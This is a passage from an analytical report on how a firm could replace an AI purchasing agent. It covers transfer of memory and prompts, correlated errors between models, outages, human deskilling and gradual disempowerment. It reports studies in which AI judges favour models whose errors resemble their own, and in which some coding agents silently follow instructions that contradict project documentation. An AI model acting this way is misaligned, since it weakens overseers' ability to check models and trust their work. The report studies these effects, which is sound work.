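Inherited memory looks more useful in other experiments, partly because they compare it with no memory at all. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), lessons stored by Claude Sonnet 5 raised Mistral Large's success rate from 6% to 29%, and lessons from Mistral raised Claude's from 25% to 31%. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) found that coding agents did better with another model's memories than with none, but best with their own. A new agent has no memories of its own at first, so if the old provider keeps the records, the realistic alternative to inherited memory is starting with none.

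Moving prompts between models seems to reduce performance less. *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026) tested four models on coding tasks and found that a prompt made for the model itself improved results by an average of 3.5 percentage points, compared with 1.3 points for a prompt made for another model. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) moved prompts between 49 pairs of models. Accuracy on chess puzzles rose in 31 cases, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) moved prompts between 11 models on a language test, and accuracy fell by 1.4% on average.

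A tuned prompt therefore tends to lose much of its benefit when it moves to another model, but it usually does little harm. These averages may not reassure a firm whose prompt contains an important rule. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), compliance under pressure was 97.1% for a Gemma model and 93.8% for a GLM model. Switching from the Gemma model to the GLM model would roughly double the rate of non-compliance, from about 3% to about 6%.

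Changing the runtime can also alter an agent's behaviour, even when the model stays the same. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, gave coding agents instructions that contradicted the project's own documentation. Gemini 3.5 Flash followed the instructions without mentioning the contradiction in three of six trials in the Gemini CLI runtime and in all six in OpenCode. Six trials per runtime are too few to estimate the size of the difference, but the result is a good reason to repeat the firm's tests after a change of runtime.

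All these experiments moved one part of an agent's work at a time, under controlled conditions. None transferred a working agent's permissions, memory and open orders together from one company's product to another's. A manufacturer would have to test that with its own agent in a planned replacement drill.

### Dependence on the shared layer

The manufacturer could become unable to operate without a common interface. If every agent reaches the suppliers through the same protocol, a serious flaw in it could stop both the incumbent and the substitute. Whoever controls the protocol could also change it in ways that favor some providers.

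The Agentic AI Foundation argues that neutral governance reduces this risk, because a single vendor that owns a basic component imposes its plans and release dates on everyone else. More than 150 organisations back A2A, including direct competitors, and they would have reason to object if one of them tried to take control. But Anthropic and OpenAI were among the three companies whose contributions launched the foundation, and a manufacturer may well want to stop using one of them. The Agent Client Protocol has a narrower base. Zed led it without JetBrains until February 2026, when Agent Client Protocol (2026) announced a lead maintainer from JetBrains.

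Depending on a published protocol is still fairly mild. The Agent Client Protocol's licence lets anyone copy and modify its code, so a firm that disliked a new version could keep using the old one, though newer agents might eventually stop supporting the old version. Users have less protection when they depend on a service that others run. Zed's *The ACP Registry is Live* (2026) describes a shared list through which developers can offer an agent to every compatible editor at once. The registry also delivers the latest version of each agent as soon as possible, which is convenient but could change an agent's behaviour before its users have tested the new version.

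The host is the most serious point of dependence, because Majid's contract deliberately sends every governed action through it. If the host fails, neither the old agent nor the new one can place an order. Majid notes that an enterprise platform, a gateway or an editor can serve as the host, and several large companies sell products with many of the necessary controls. In coding, JetBrains wants its editor to take this role. Tessl (2025) reported that a JetBrains product manager told users the editor would "mediate access to files, the terminal, and other tools". A principal that rents its host may have replaced its dependence on one provider with dependence on another.

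The best reply to this objection is that a principal can own the host, whereas few firms could build a leading AI model. A host needs a database, a store of logins and software that checks permissions, all familiar technology. Owning them would put the manufacturer in the position of Hart and Moore's employer, who can dismiss one worker and keep the assets. The work is still demanding, since the host must be secure, survive crashes and cover every route to the suppliers. A small manufacturer might reasonably rent the software while keeping the supplier accounts in its own name and an up-to-date copy of the records on its own system. The EU Data Act's rules on switching cloud services may help some customers recover records from a rented host.

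A copy of the records is useful only if another host can act on it. Majid's six conditions cover replacing the runtime but keeping the host, and the contract doesn't require hosts to store their records in a common format. A second host that could read the order history but not the holds might send order 18 while order 17 was already on its way. To check for this, the manufacturer can start a second host from the copied records, connect it to test accounts instead of real suppliers, and propose the duplicate order.

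## Experiments on how alike the alternative models are

Even a smooth handover doesn't help if the new agent's model misreads volume discounts in the same way as the old one. The manufacturer needs a substitute with similar ability but different faults. But the training that brings rival models up to the same standard may also leave them with the same weaknesses. Since 2025, researchers have tried to measure how far this has happened.

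### Correlated error

Two models have correlated errors if they fail on the same questions more often than expected from their separate error rates. How often they agree overall doesn't measure this, because accurate models agree on most questions by both being right.

Suppose that two models answer 1,000 questions with four options each, and that each model gets 80% right. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 20% of 20% of the questions, or 40. Choosing at random among the three wrong options, they would give the same wrong answer on about 13 of those. A pair with correlated errors could have the same accuracy but a very different pattern:

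| Out of 1,000 questions | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 640 | 700 |
| Only one right | 320 | 200 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 27 | 40 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 13 | 60 |

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures similarity as the agreement beyond chance, divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Independent models score 0 and identical models score 1. Of 1,000 questions, the correlated pair agrees on 760 and the independent pair on 653, so the correlated pair scores (0.760 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.31. The full version of the measure also uses the probability that each model gives to every option.

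A formula in Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, links the correlation between two models' errors to how often both are wrong. Dividing it by the incumbent's error rate gives the shared-fault fraction:

*σ* = *p*₂ + *ρ* · √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₁)/*p*₁)

Here *p*₁ is the incumbent's error rate, *p*₂ the substitute's, and *ρ* the correlation between their errors. In the correlated pair, *ρ* is 0.375 and *σ* is 0.5, so the substitute also fails on 100 of the 200 questions the incumbent gets wrong. Even if their errors were independent, *σ* would be 0.2, because the substitute gets a fifth of all questions wrong.

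A substitute's accuracy can therefore matter more than how different it is from the incumbent. A substitute with a 20% error rate and a correlation of 0.1 with the incumbent would share 28% of the incumbent's faults, while one with a 5% error rate and a correlation of 0.3 would share 18%.

The right way to count shared faults also depends on the complaint. If the manufacturer objects to overpaying, any overpayment on the same order counts. If it objects that the agent favours one supplier, only the same wrong choice counts, and the fraction in the example falls from 0.5 to 0.3.

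### Shared wrong answers in tests

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared every pair of models on two public leaderboards to see how often both chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, where 71 models each answered 14,042 four-option questions, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against a third if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, where 349 models answered 12,032 questions that mostly had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, against 13% for random picks.

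Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, a task closer to choosing a supplier. They rated 450 of the pairings themselves and compared the models' ratings with their own. The models' differences from the human ratings were strongly correlated here too. Some of this correlation may come from the human ratings, because an unusual human rating makes every model look wrong in the same direction.

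More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each only with other developers' models in its group. A principal that switches between leading models would then face fewer errors than one that switches between weaker models, but a larger share of those errors would be the same after the switch.

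The trend has exceptions. *Response drift across frontier large language models*, a 2026 comparison on 62 tasks, found a correlation of only 0.12 between the deviation scores of Claude and Gemini, the two best performers, compared with an average of 0.90 for the weaker models. Sixty-two tasks is a small sample, but the result is a reason not to assume that the best models always fail together.

Having many models to choose from helps less than it seems to. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Some available model would have avoided almost any given mistake, but it is hard for the principal to know which one beforehand.

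Choosing a substitute from a different family of models helps only a little. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from five families on true and false claims by applying simple classifiers to each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly.

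The models that Kim and Goel tested, from families such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, are now several generations old. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models from 20 providers, including GPT-5.6, to find which kind of difference between models predicts that they will fail separately. They collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much two models' answers differed in meaning and in structure. To measure structure, they used compression software, which shortens text by finding repeated patterns. Two answers that compress much better together than apart share such patterns. To control for the answers' length and characters, they repeated the comparison with the characters shuffled.

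They then checked which pairs of models gave the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. With accuracy and meaning held fixed, pairs that differed more in structure shared fewer wrong answers on all ten, although the average correlation was only −0.22. With structure held fixed, pairs that differed more in meaning did not share fewer wrong answers. Groups of five models chosen for different structure gave 11.4 wrong majority votes per 100 questions, against 12.7 for other equally accurate groups. A principal could use the method to shortlist substitutes without knowing any correct answers, but the effect is too weak for the method to replace testing them on the principal's own work.

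### Open-ended writing and forecasts

Much of an agent's work has no single right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and analysed 25 of the models in detail, using 50 responses from each model to each request. They converted the responses into lists of numbers that represent meaning and compared them. The average similarity between responses from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Most models compared time to a river when asked for a metaphor about it, and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some identical phrases when they described a range of phone cases.

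Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) replied in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these scores are less remarkable than they look. Two responses to the same request share a subject and a format even when their ideas differ, so the score for responses to unrelated requests, about 0.11, is too low a baseline for judging a score of 0.8. Responses to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically scored 0.70 to 0.72. Some convergence remained under this stricter comparison, since pairs in the original data exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

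Schaeffer and colleagues also tested 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and the river appeared in 80.5% of their metaphors about time. Nobody has a reliable figure for how often people would choose it. A pilot survey did not provide one, because Schaeffer and colleagues suspected that most of the supposedly human answers came from AI. They found that rewording the request made the responses more varied, so a principal annoyed by an agent's stock phrases should try rewording the prompt before switching providers. Tieman and Markou's results on meaning suggest that similar phrasing is a poor indicator of shared faults.

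Forecasts are closer to a buyer's work, and they have right answers. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a yes on 568 settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, and changed little when Spiro removed the 27% of questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro estimates that asking all three models is worth about 1.3 independent forecasts. The usual formula for averaging correlated estimates gives about 1.2.

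Those correlations overstate how alike the models are. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no, so errors correlate partly because all the forecasters face the same outcomes. Two forecasters who answered 30% and 40% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if neither knew anything about the questions or the other's forecasts. Spiro compares the models' correlations with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but those come from earlier research, not from these 568 questions. A fair comparison would need individual people's forecasts on the same questions.

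### The dispute over baselines

All these findings compare the models with how independent models are assumed to behave. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) show in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that the choice of comparison can decide the result. Their paper reanalyses data from the Kim study, which Garg also worked on, and Goel and colleagues' method.

The two models in the table were both wrong on 100 questions. If their errors were independent and every question were equally hard, both would be wrong on only about 40. But suppose that 800 questions are easy, with each model wrong on 7.5% of them, and 200 are hard, with each wrong on 70%. Each model's accuracy is still 80%, but errors that are independent within each group would now leave both models wrong on 98 hard questions and four or five easy ones, slightly more than the 100 observed. Differences in difficulty could therefore account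 for all of the apparent similarity between the models.

The answers can also match because one wrong option is especially tempting. If three-quarters of wrong answers go to that option and an eighth to each of the other two, two independent models that are both wrong will choose the same option 59% of the time, close to the 60 in 100 in the example.

Jo and colleagues applied this idea to the leaderboard data with a model from educational testing. It sets the probability of a correct response to

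Φ(*aθ* + *d*)

where *θ* is the model's ability, *d* reflects how easy the item is, *a* is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ turns the total into a probability. They treated each answer option as a separate item, so the calculation also allows for tempting wrong options. Once they included difficulty, the excess correlations shrank greatly, and some on HELM became slightly negative.

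We can't yet conclude that the models are independent, because the only evidence of a question's difficulty is how many models miss it. Suppose none of the models in a test know suppliers' holiday deadlines. They all fail the questions about deadlines, so the questions look hard and the shared ignorance looks like bad luck. Adding an experienced buyer who answers those questions easily would reveal the models' common fault.

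In real data, Jo and colleagues found almost no excess correlation among OpenAI's models when they analysed those models alone. As they added other companies' models, OpenAI's began to look alike. The same happened with 40 closely related statistical models that predicted people's incomes. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty and ability can explain away any pattern of agreement, so an analyst can't determine from the data alone when to stop adding detail.

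Jo and colleagues think the models on the HELM leaderboard are too similar in origin to show whether a monoculture exists. The Hugging Face leaderboard covers a wider range of developers, and its models formed two clusters that corresponded more closely to who had built them than to which subjects they were good at. Jo and colleagues take this as evidence of some real monoculture.

The dispute affects what the manufacturer should do about shared faults more than it affects the size of the shared-fault fraction. If the incumbent and the substitute both misprice the same 100 orders, switching leaves all 100 mispriced, whether the orders are hard or the models share a blind spot. If the orders are hard, another model of similar ability is unlikely to do better, and the manufacturer might get more from spending on better price data. If the models share a blind spot, a person or an unusual model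 may get the orders right immediately.

### Where shared faults might come from

Shared training data is the most commonly proposed cause of shared failures. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) prove for simple yes-or-no classifiers that gaps in shared data can make models fail in the same way. Suppose that one supplier in 1,000 offers an unusual kind of discount, and that developers train on 1,000 randomly chosen examples. The chance that a sample includes no such supplier is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. If three developers share one sample, this is also the chance that all three models lack the evidence, but if each uses a separate sample, the chance falls to 5%. Retraining on the same sample can correct errors caused by chance during training, but it can't supply a missing example. Real developers' data overlap only in part, so the proof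 shows how shared data could cause shared failures but not how much of the problem it explains.

Some evidence suggests that models picked up some of their faults from human writing. Spiro compared the models' average bias on five topics with the bias of Metaculus forecasters before ChatGPT's release, and found a correlation of 0.87. For example, both groups greatly overestimated the chance of a yes on technology questions. Five topics are too few to establish much, but if models did learn these faults from people, a firm's own buyers may lean the same way as the agent they would replace. The buyers could still do better than the agent, as the forecasting community did, with an average squared error of 0.084, about half that of the best model.

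Similar training methods are a second possible explanation. In a preliminary analysis, Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more strongly with accuracy among models that developers had trained to follow instructions. They also found signs that a different internal design, called Mamba, may not be enough to make a model's errors different. On Hugging Face, Kim and colleagues found that sharing a base design was associated with about 8 percentage points more agreement on wrong answers, and sharing a developer with about 7. On HELM, the increase associated with a shared developer was only 2 points. These findings don't establish causes, because nobody trained matching models that differed in only one respect.

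Training can also make models behave differently. In tests of up to 60 models, Parikh found that they converged on trivial choices, with 27 of 44 answering "serendipity" at least once in four requests for a word, but that their conduct under pressure varied with the company that built them. In the coding test, where instructions contradicted a project's documentation, Codex followed the instructions without comment in all six trials, while Claude Code, Opus 5, Fable 5 and Kimi K3 never did. Switching providers looks like a remedy for that fault, though six trials can't show that it would always work.

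The third proposed cause, and the least well supported, is that developers train models on other models' output. Jiang and colleagues mentioned it as a possible explanation but did not test it, and Tieman and Markou suspect it too. In the most suggestive case, from Kim and colleagues' data, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. One model might have learned from the other, or both might share an origin that neither company disclosed. Outsiders can't tell which without the training records.

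### Estimating the fraction for one's own tasks

A fraction measured on a law exam or a forecasting site is weak evidence about purchasing, so a principal has to measure its own. The manufacturer could start with 1,000 past orders that its staff have checked, 50 of which the agent got wrong. It would then give each candidate the information available at the time for those 50 orders and for a random 200 of the 950 that the agent got right. It should also retest the incumbent, because models don't always repeat their answers. The results below are hypothetical.

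| Who takes the test | Repeats of the 50 errors | Errors on the 200 other orders | Estimated errors in 1,000 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent, run again | 38 | 3 | 52 |
| Substitute A | 30 | 4 | 49 |
| Substitute B | 18 | 20 | 113 |
| Experienced buyer | 12 | 6 | 41 |

Substitute A's shared-fault fraction is again 0.6. But the incumbent repeats only 38 of its own errors, so some of the apparent improvement is luck that the incumbent would have had too. Dividing A's 30 shared errors by 38 gives a fairer fraction of 0.79. On the manufacturer's earlier figures, that would raise the tolerance threshold from 175,000 to about 330,000 a month. Substitute B shares far fewer of the old faults but is by far the worst choice, because it adds so many new ones.

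The experienced buyer's result helps answer the question that Jo and colleagues raise. If the buyer had also missed most of the 50 orders, the likely explanation would be that the orders were difficult. Since the buyer missed only 12, the two models probably share a weakness that people don't have. This comparison is valid only if the buyer hadn't worked on the original orders or seen how they turned out.

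Fifty errors are enough for only a rough estimate. If a substitute repeats 30 of 50 errors, the 95% confidence interval for the fraction repeated runs from 0.46 to 0.72. With 120 of 200, it narrows to between 0.53 and 0.67. A firm that tries ten substitutes on the same cases will also tend to pick one that did well partly by chance, so it should hold back some cases to test the one it picks. It should also weight errors by cost. If the 30 errors that Substitute A repeats account for 90% of the money lost, the fraction that matters to the manufacturer is 0.9.

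People should grade the models' answers, or at least check a sample of the grades. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own, even after accounting for the models' accuracy. One Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67% of the time, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. A manufacturer that let its current agent grade possible replacements would tend to choose the one most like that agent.

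Gorbett and colleagues offer a way to find the minimum number of errors two models share when nobody knows the right answers. The tester gives each model two statements of which exactly one must be true, such as "supplier A's total price is above 40,000" and "supplier A's total price is 40,000 or less", and asks about them separately. A model that accepts both has contradicted itself. If the incumbent and the substitute both accept both statements, they share an error, whatever the price is. In the paper's illustration, two models accept the same false statement in 10 pairs out of 100, and in six of those they also accept the true one. The check finds those six but misses the other four, where both models accept only the false statement, so finding no shared contradictions doesn't show that the substitute is free of the incumbent's errors.

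The estimate also goes out of date when either provider changes its model. Repeating the test needn't cost much once the cases exist. Parikh ran fixed behavioural tests on each new release for a median of three cents per model, and about two dollars per coding agent setup. Parikh recommends adding fresh cases each time, because published ones can end up in a later model's training data. This risk is lower for a firm that keeps its past orders private, unless it sent them to the provider during the last test under terms that allow training on them.

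## Outages, bans and lost skills: replacing AI with people

In the hypothetical test on past orders, the experienced buyer made fewer errors than any of the AI agents. The manufacturer can act on that result only if it still employs, or can hire, enough such buyers to handle as many orders as the agent now places. It may be able to stop using any one agent but not all of them.

A firm that can swap one AI agent for another may still be unable to replace AI with people, because every swap leaves an AI agent in place. If a law suspended AI purchasing agents altogether, having three vendors ready to take over would not help. Easy swapping might even make it harder to return to people, since a firm that can always find another agent has less reason to keep paying human buyers it rarely uses.

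### When AI suddenly became unavailable

*Beyond Code* (2025), a study of software developers, argues that suddenly losing access to a tool gives better evidence of its effect than gradual adoption does. People who choose to adopt a tool may differ in skill or motivation from those who don't. The study treats a uniform loss of access, by contrast, as a shock that reaches all users at once.

In an early case, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns on 1 April 2023 and lifted the ban late that month. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared programmers in Italy with programmers in Austria and France, using public records from the code-sharing site GitHub. Among Italian users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing software on a given day fell by about half for two working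 days and then recovered. Broader measures of their output showed no significant change.

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced that analysis with a larger one, which covered more than 36,000 users and added Spain to the comparison. It found no significant effect on overall output in the four working days after the ban. Users with newer accounts, whom the paper classed as less experienced, were about 10% more likely to produce something during the first two days, and the effect then shrank. However, an Italian user's daily chance of closing an issue (a listed bug or task) fell by about a third from a base of 1.4%.

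The halving in the first paper therefore depended on one measure and one group of users. The ban was also a weak test of life without AI. ChatGPT was four months old, so most programmers had learned to program without it. GitHub's AI coding assistant, Copilot, stayed available, and Kreitmeir and Raschky found a jump in Italian searches for software to bypass the block.

More recent evidence comes from a market where AI use is routine. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of 5,868 service incidents at 30 providers between January 2025 and October 2026, and matched it with records from Ethereum, a public blockchain. Ethereum records both the release of new trading programs and trades by existing ones. Wu compared days with an Anthropic or OpenAI outage with other days, adjusting for weekday and month.

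On the day of an eight-hour outage, the number of accounts releasing a new trading program fell to 67% of its usual level (95% confidence interval of 49% to 92%). It was at 66% two days later and appeared to rebound the day after that. Over four days, about 15% fewer accounts released programs than expected. The same operators' releases of other kinds of program did not fall significantly, so a general slowdown on those days is a less likely explanation.

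Programs already running kept trading at almost exactly their normal rate. They follow fixed rules and act within milliseconds, too fast to consult a language model. Forced sales of borrowers' collateral were less common during outages, but the timing of these sales did not clearly match the outages, and Wu left the cause unresolved.

The manufacturer could use this difference between writing software and running it. If its agent chooses a supplier for each order, an outage stops the ordering. If the agent has instead written a program that reorders standard parts whenever stock runs low, that program could keep running without any AI, though there might be nobody able to change it until the service returned.

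Outages also affect stock trading. Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market* describes a study by Cheng, Lin and Zhao of eight ChatGPT outages, averaging about two hours each, during US trading hours in 2023. Trading volume fell to roughly 10% below average, starting about 30 minutes into an outage. Xiaoxue He's *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* found a 5.6% fall in trading by private investors, and no significant effect in a placebo test. These results show that investors were using ChatGPT, but an investor who postpones a trade for two hours may lose nothing.

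None of these events cut off access to all AI. The Italian ban covered one product, and most outages affect one provider at a time. Wu could not see which traders used which provider or whether they switched to another during an outage. The estimates therefore combine dependence on a provider with the difficulty of switching quickly, and can't show what would happen if every AI service stopped.

### Working without any AI

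A few studies have asked people to give up AI entirely. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, had ten heavy users in South Korea work without language models for four days and keep a diary. Participants postponed some tasks, dropped others and accepted lower standards in their writing. One normally preferred to get a second opinion by switching from ChatGPT to Grok rather than by asking another person. But during the four days, some turned to colleagues and found them more helpful than the AI.

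Six of the ten participants were students, and the study had no comparison group. One participant said she would not have taken part if a coding assignment had been due, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. A voluntary study can therefore miss the work that people are least able to do without AI.

The research organisation METR (2026) had the same difficulty on a larger scale. It paid experienced programmers $50 an hour to work on their own projects, and randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

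This is evidence of unwillingness rather than lost ability, and METR thinks cutting pay from $150 an hour contributed to it. Unwillingness still matters to a principal, because staff who could do the work by hand may demand more money or leave. The study also understates how much longer work takes without AI, because it was missing many of the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time. Among newly recruited programmers, it estimated that AI shortened tasks by 4%, with a range from 15% shorter to 9% longer.

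### When the provider ends the service

A provider can also cut off a customer. In June 2025, Anthropic cut off most direct access to its Claude models for Windsurf, a maker of AI coding software. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said the company had less than five days' notice. Windsurf promoted Google's Gemini to its users and looked for capacity at other companies that hosted Claude. A year earlier, OpenAI announced it would block access to its models from China and other places it did not support, and Chinese developers of competing models offered to help affected customers switch to them.

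In both cases the customers' main alternative was another AI service. The cut-offs therefore tested whether one provider could replace another, and they provide little evidence about whether people could have done the work.

A firm with a good substitute lined up may still need people to fill in, because its provider can end the service before the substitute is ready. Suppose the manufacturer needs six weeks to move to another agent, and its provider can end the service on five days' notice. For more than five weeks, only people or simple software could place the orders. The provider's notice period therefore matters as much as the manufacturer's, although a buyer worried about lock-in may check only how much notice it must give itself.

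### Whether people keep the skill

The most discussed evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out growths on the screen. The doctors then had the AI on some days but not others. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 unaided examinations from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

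The doctors were not a random sample, and no similar group worked without AI over the same months. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, names seasonal variation, changes in the mix of patients and trends over time as other possible causes, but still treats the result as an early warning. Patients in the second period were slightly younger and more often male. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they did not know why 37% of the patients had been referred. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed.

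Romańczyk suspected that over-reliance on the AI was part of the explanation (Rogelberg, *Fortune*, 2025). Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible (Science Media Centre Spain, *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, 2025).

A later Norwegian trial did not find the same loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of AI use, and counted the examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. The odds ratios in the table compare the odds of a find after AI use with the odds before it, so a figure below 1 means doctors found less. The Polish figure is adjusted for differences between patients, but the Norwegian figures are adjusted only for differences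 between doctors.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards | Odds ratio, after against before (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, experienced | 28.4% | not compared here | 22.4% | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) |
| Norwegian, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |
| Norwegian, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |

The Norwegian ranges are wide enough to include a moderate loss, and three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The experienced doctors also did no better with the AI than without it, so they may never have come to rely on it. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, presents another colonoscopy study as a reassuring sign that doctors can learn from the AI. Together, the studies make some loss of skill plausible but don't show that it is usual.

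AI assistance can also leave people better at their jobs. Wu cites Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, who found that customer-support staff who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace during outages. The staff had apparently learned from its suggestions.

Programmers may learn less when they use an AI assistant. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to learn an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz soon afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. The trial was small and brief, and it measured how well people learned a new skill, not how quickly they lost an existing one.

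AI may also lead people into work they never knew how to do alone. Quispe (2026), in *Coding Beyond Your Training*, followed 5,838 developers and estimated that adopting the coding agent Claude Code increased the number of programming languages they used in a month by 0.83. Some may have learned the new languages properly, while others may now be responsible for code they could not maintain without the agent. These two groups cannot be told apart by counting the languages they use.

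In the colonoscopy and customer-support studies, people kept doing the job with AI assistance. The manufacturer's two buyers handed over their job completely and moved to other work, so they get no practice. They could lose more skill than these studies measured.

### Whether there are enough people

Skill may not be the main obstacle. The share of the work that people could take back is roughly

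*n*·*r*·*k*/*V*

where *n* is the number of people available, *r* the orders each used to handle in a month, *k* the fraction of that pace they have kept, and *V* the number of orders the firm now places. Suppose the two buyers each handled 500 orders a month and have kept 80% of their pace, but the firm has grown and its agent now places 4,000 orders. The buyers could handle 800 of them, or 20%. If they had lost no skill at all, they could handle 25%. The manufacturer would need ten buyers working at the reduced pace to do everything.

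These figures are hypothetical, but they show why a retraining course might add little. It would be better for the firm to decide in advance which fifth of the orders keeps the production line running, much as the US aviation agency cut flights when it lost most of its controllers. A drill without AI could test whether the buyers can handle those orders.

A firm can hire eight more buyers only if trained buyers are available. If most manufacturers have used agents for ten years, few people will have entered the trade, and every firm will be looking for them at the same time. A firm's ability to go back to using people therefore depends partly on how many other firms have kept their buyers.

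### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this concern from firms to whole societies. They argue that economies and states serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Economies and states also need human work and thought to function, so they can't neglect people too badly for too long. If AI does most of that work, strikes lose their force and people earn little in wages to spend. A state funded by taxes on AI profits also has less reason to listen to its citizens.

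Competition is enough to cause this, even if no AI system rebels or plots, because firms that keep people in charge of decisions lose business to firms that don't. Losses in one area also make it harder to resist in others, since companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to influence the laws that might have stopped them. Kulveit and colleagues add that people stop investing in human skills as soon as they expect AI to take over a task, which would hasten the shortage of trained buyers.

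The argument concerns how easily a society's institutions could do without people, which is the reverse of the replaceability test. In Emerson's terms, people would depend more on AI while firms and governments would depend less on people, and both changes would reduce human power.

It also gives a reason why keeping human skills might not be enough. In the earlier purchasing example, human buyers cost 60,000 a month more than the agent, and switching back to them was worthwhile only once the agent caused more than 110,000 of harm a month. If better agents widened that gap to 600,000, the threshold would rise to 650,000, even if the buyers had lost none of their skill. A firm that switched back anyway could lose customers to rivals that kept their agents.

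The economist Tyler Cowen objected that humans were never in control. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a commentary on the paper, Zvi replies that no single group was in control, but that power has always required human cooperation. People could eventually change or replace institutions that failed them badly enough. Cowen also doubted that AI systems would collude against people, but the argument does not depend on collusion.

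A harder problem for the theory is that being needed has often given people little power, as Weber pointed out about slaves. Kulveit and colleagues accept that societies dependent on human labour have done terrible things to people, but they claim that this dependence limits how badly a system can treat people before it collapses. The outage and skill studies can't test that claim because they measure how people cope without AI for hours or months, not how institutions would behave if they no longer needed people.

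### Minimum levels of human participation

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report from the research institute RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose a way to track such a change. They model decisions using decisive coalitions, which are groups that can settle a matter if their members agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would leave it unable to settle the matter. They would measure how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and how many of their members are human.

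In this model, people can lose influence if fewer of them take part in decisions, if AI systems gain a say, or if AI systems determine which options reach the people who decide. For fields such as democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure, Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions. They also want organisations to assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which would require keeping the necessary expertise.

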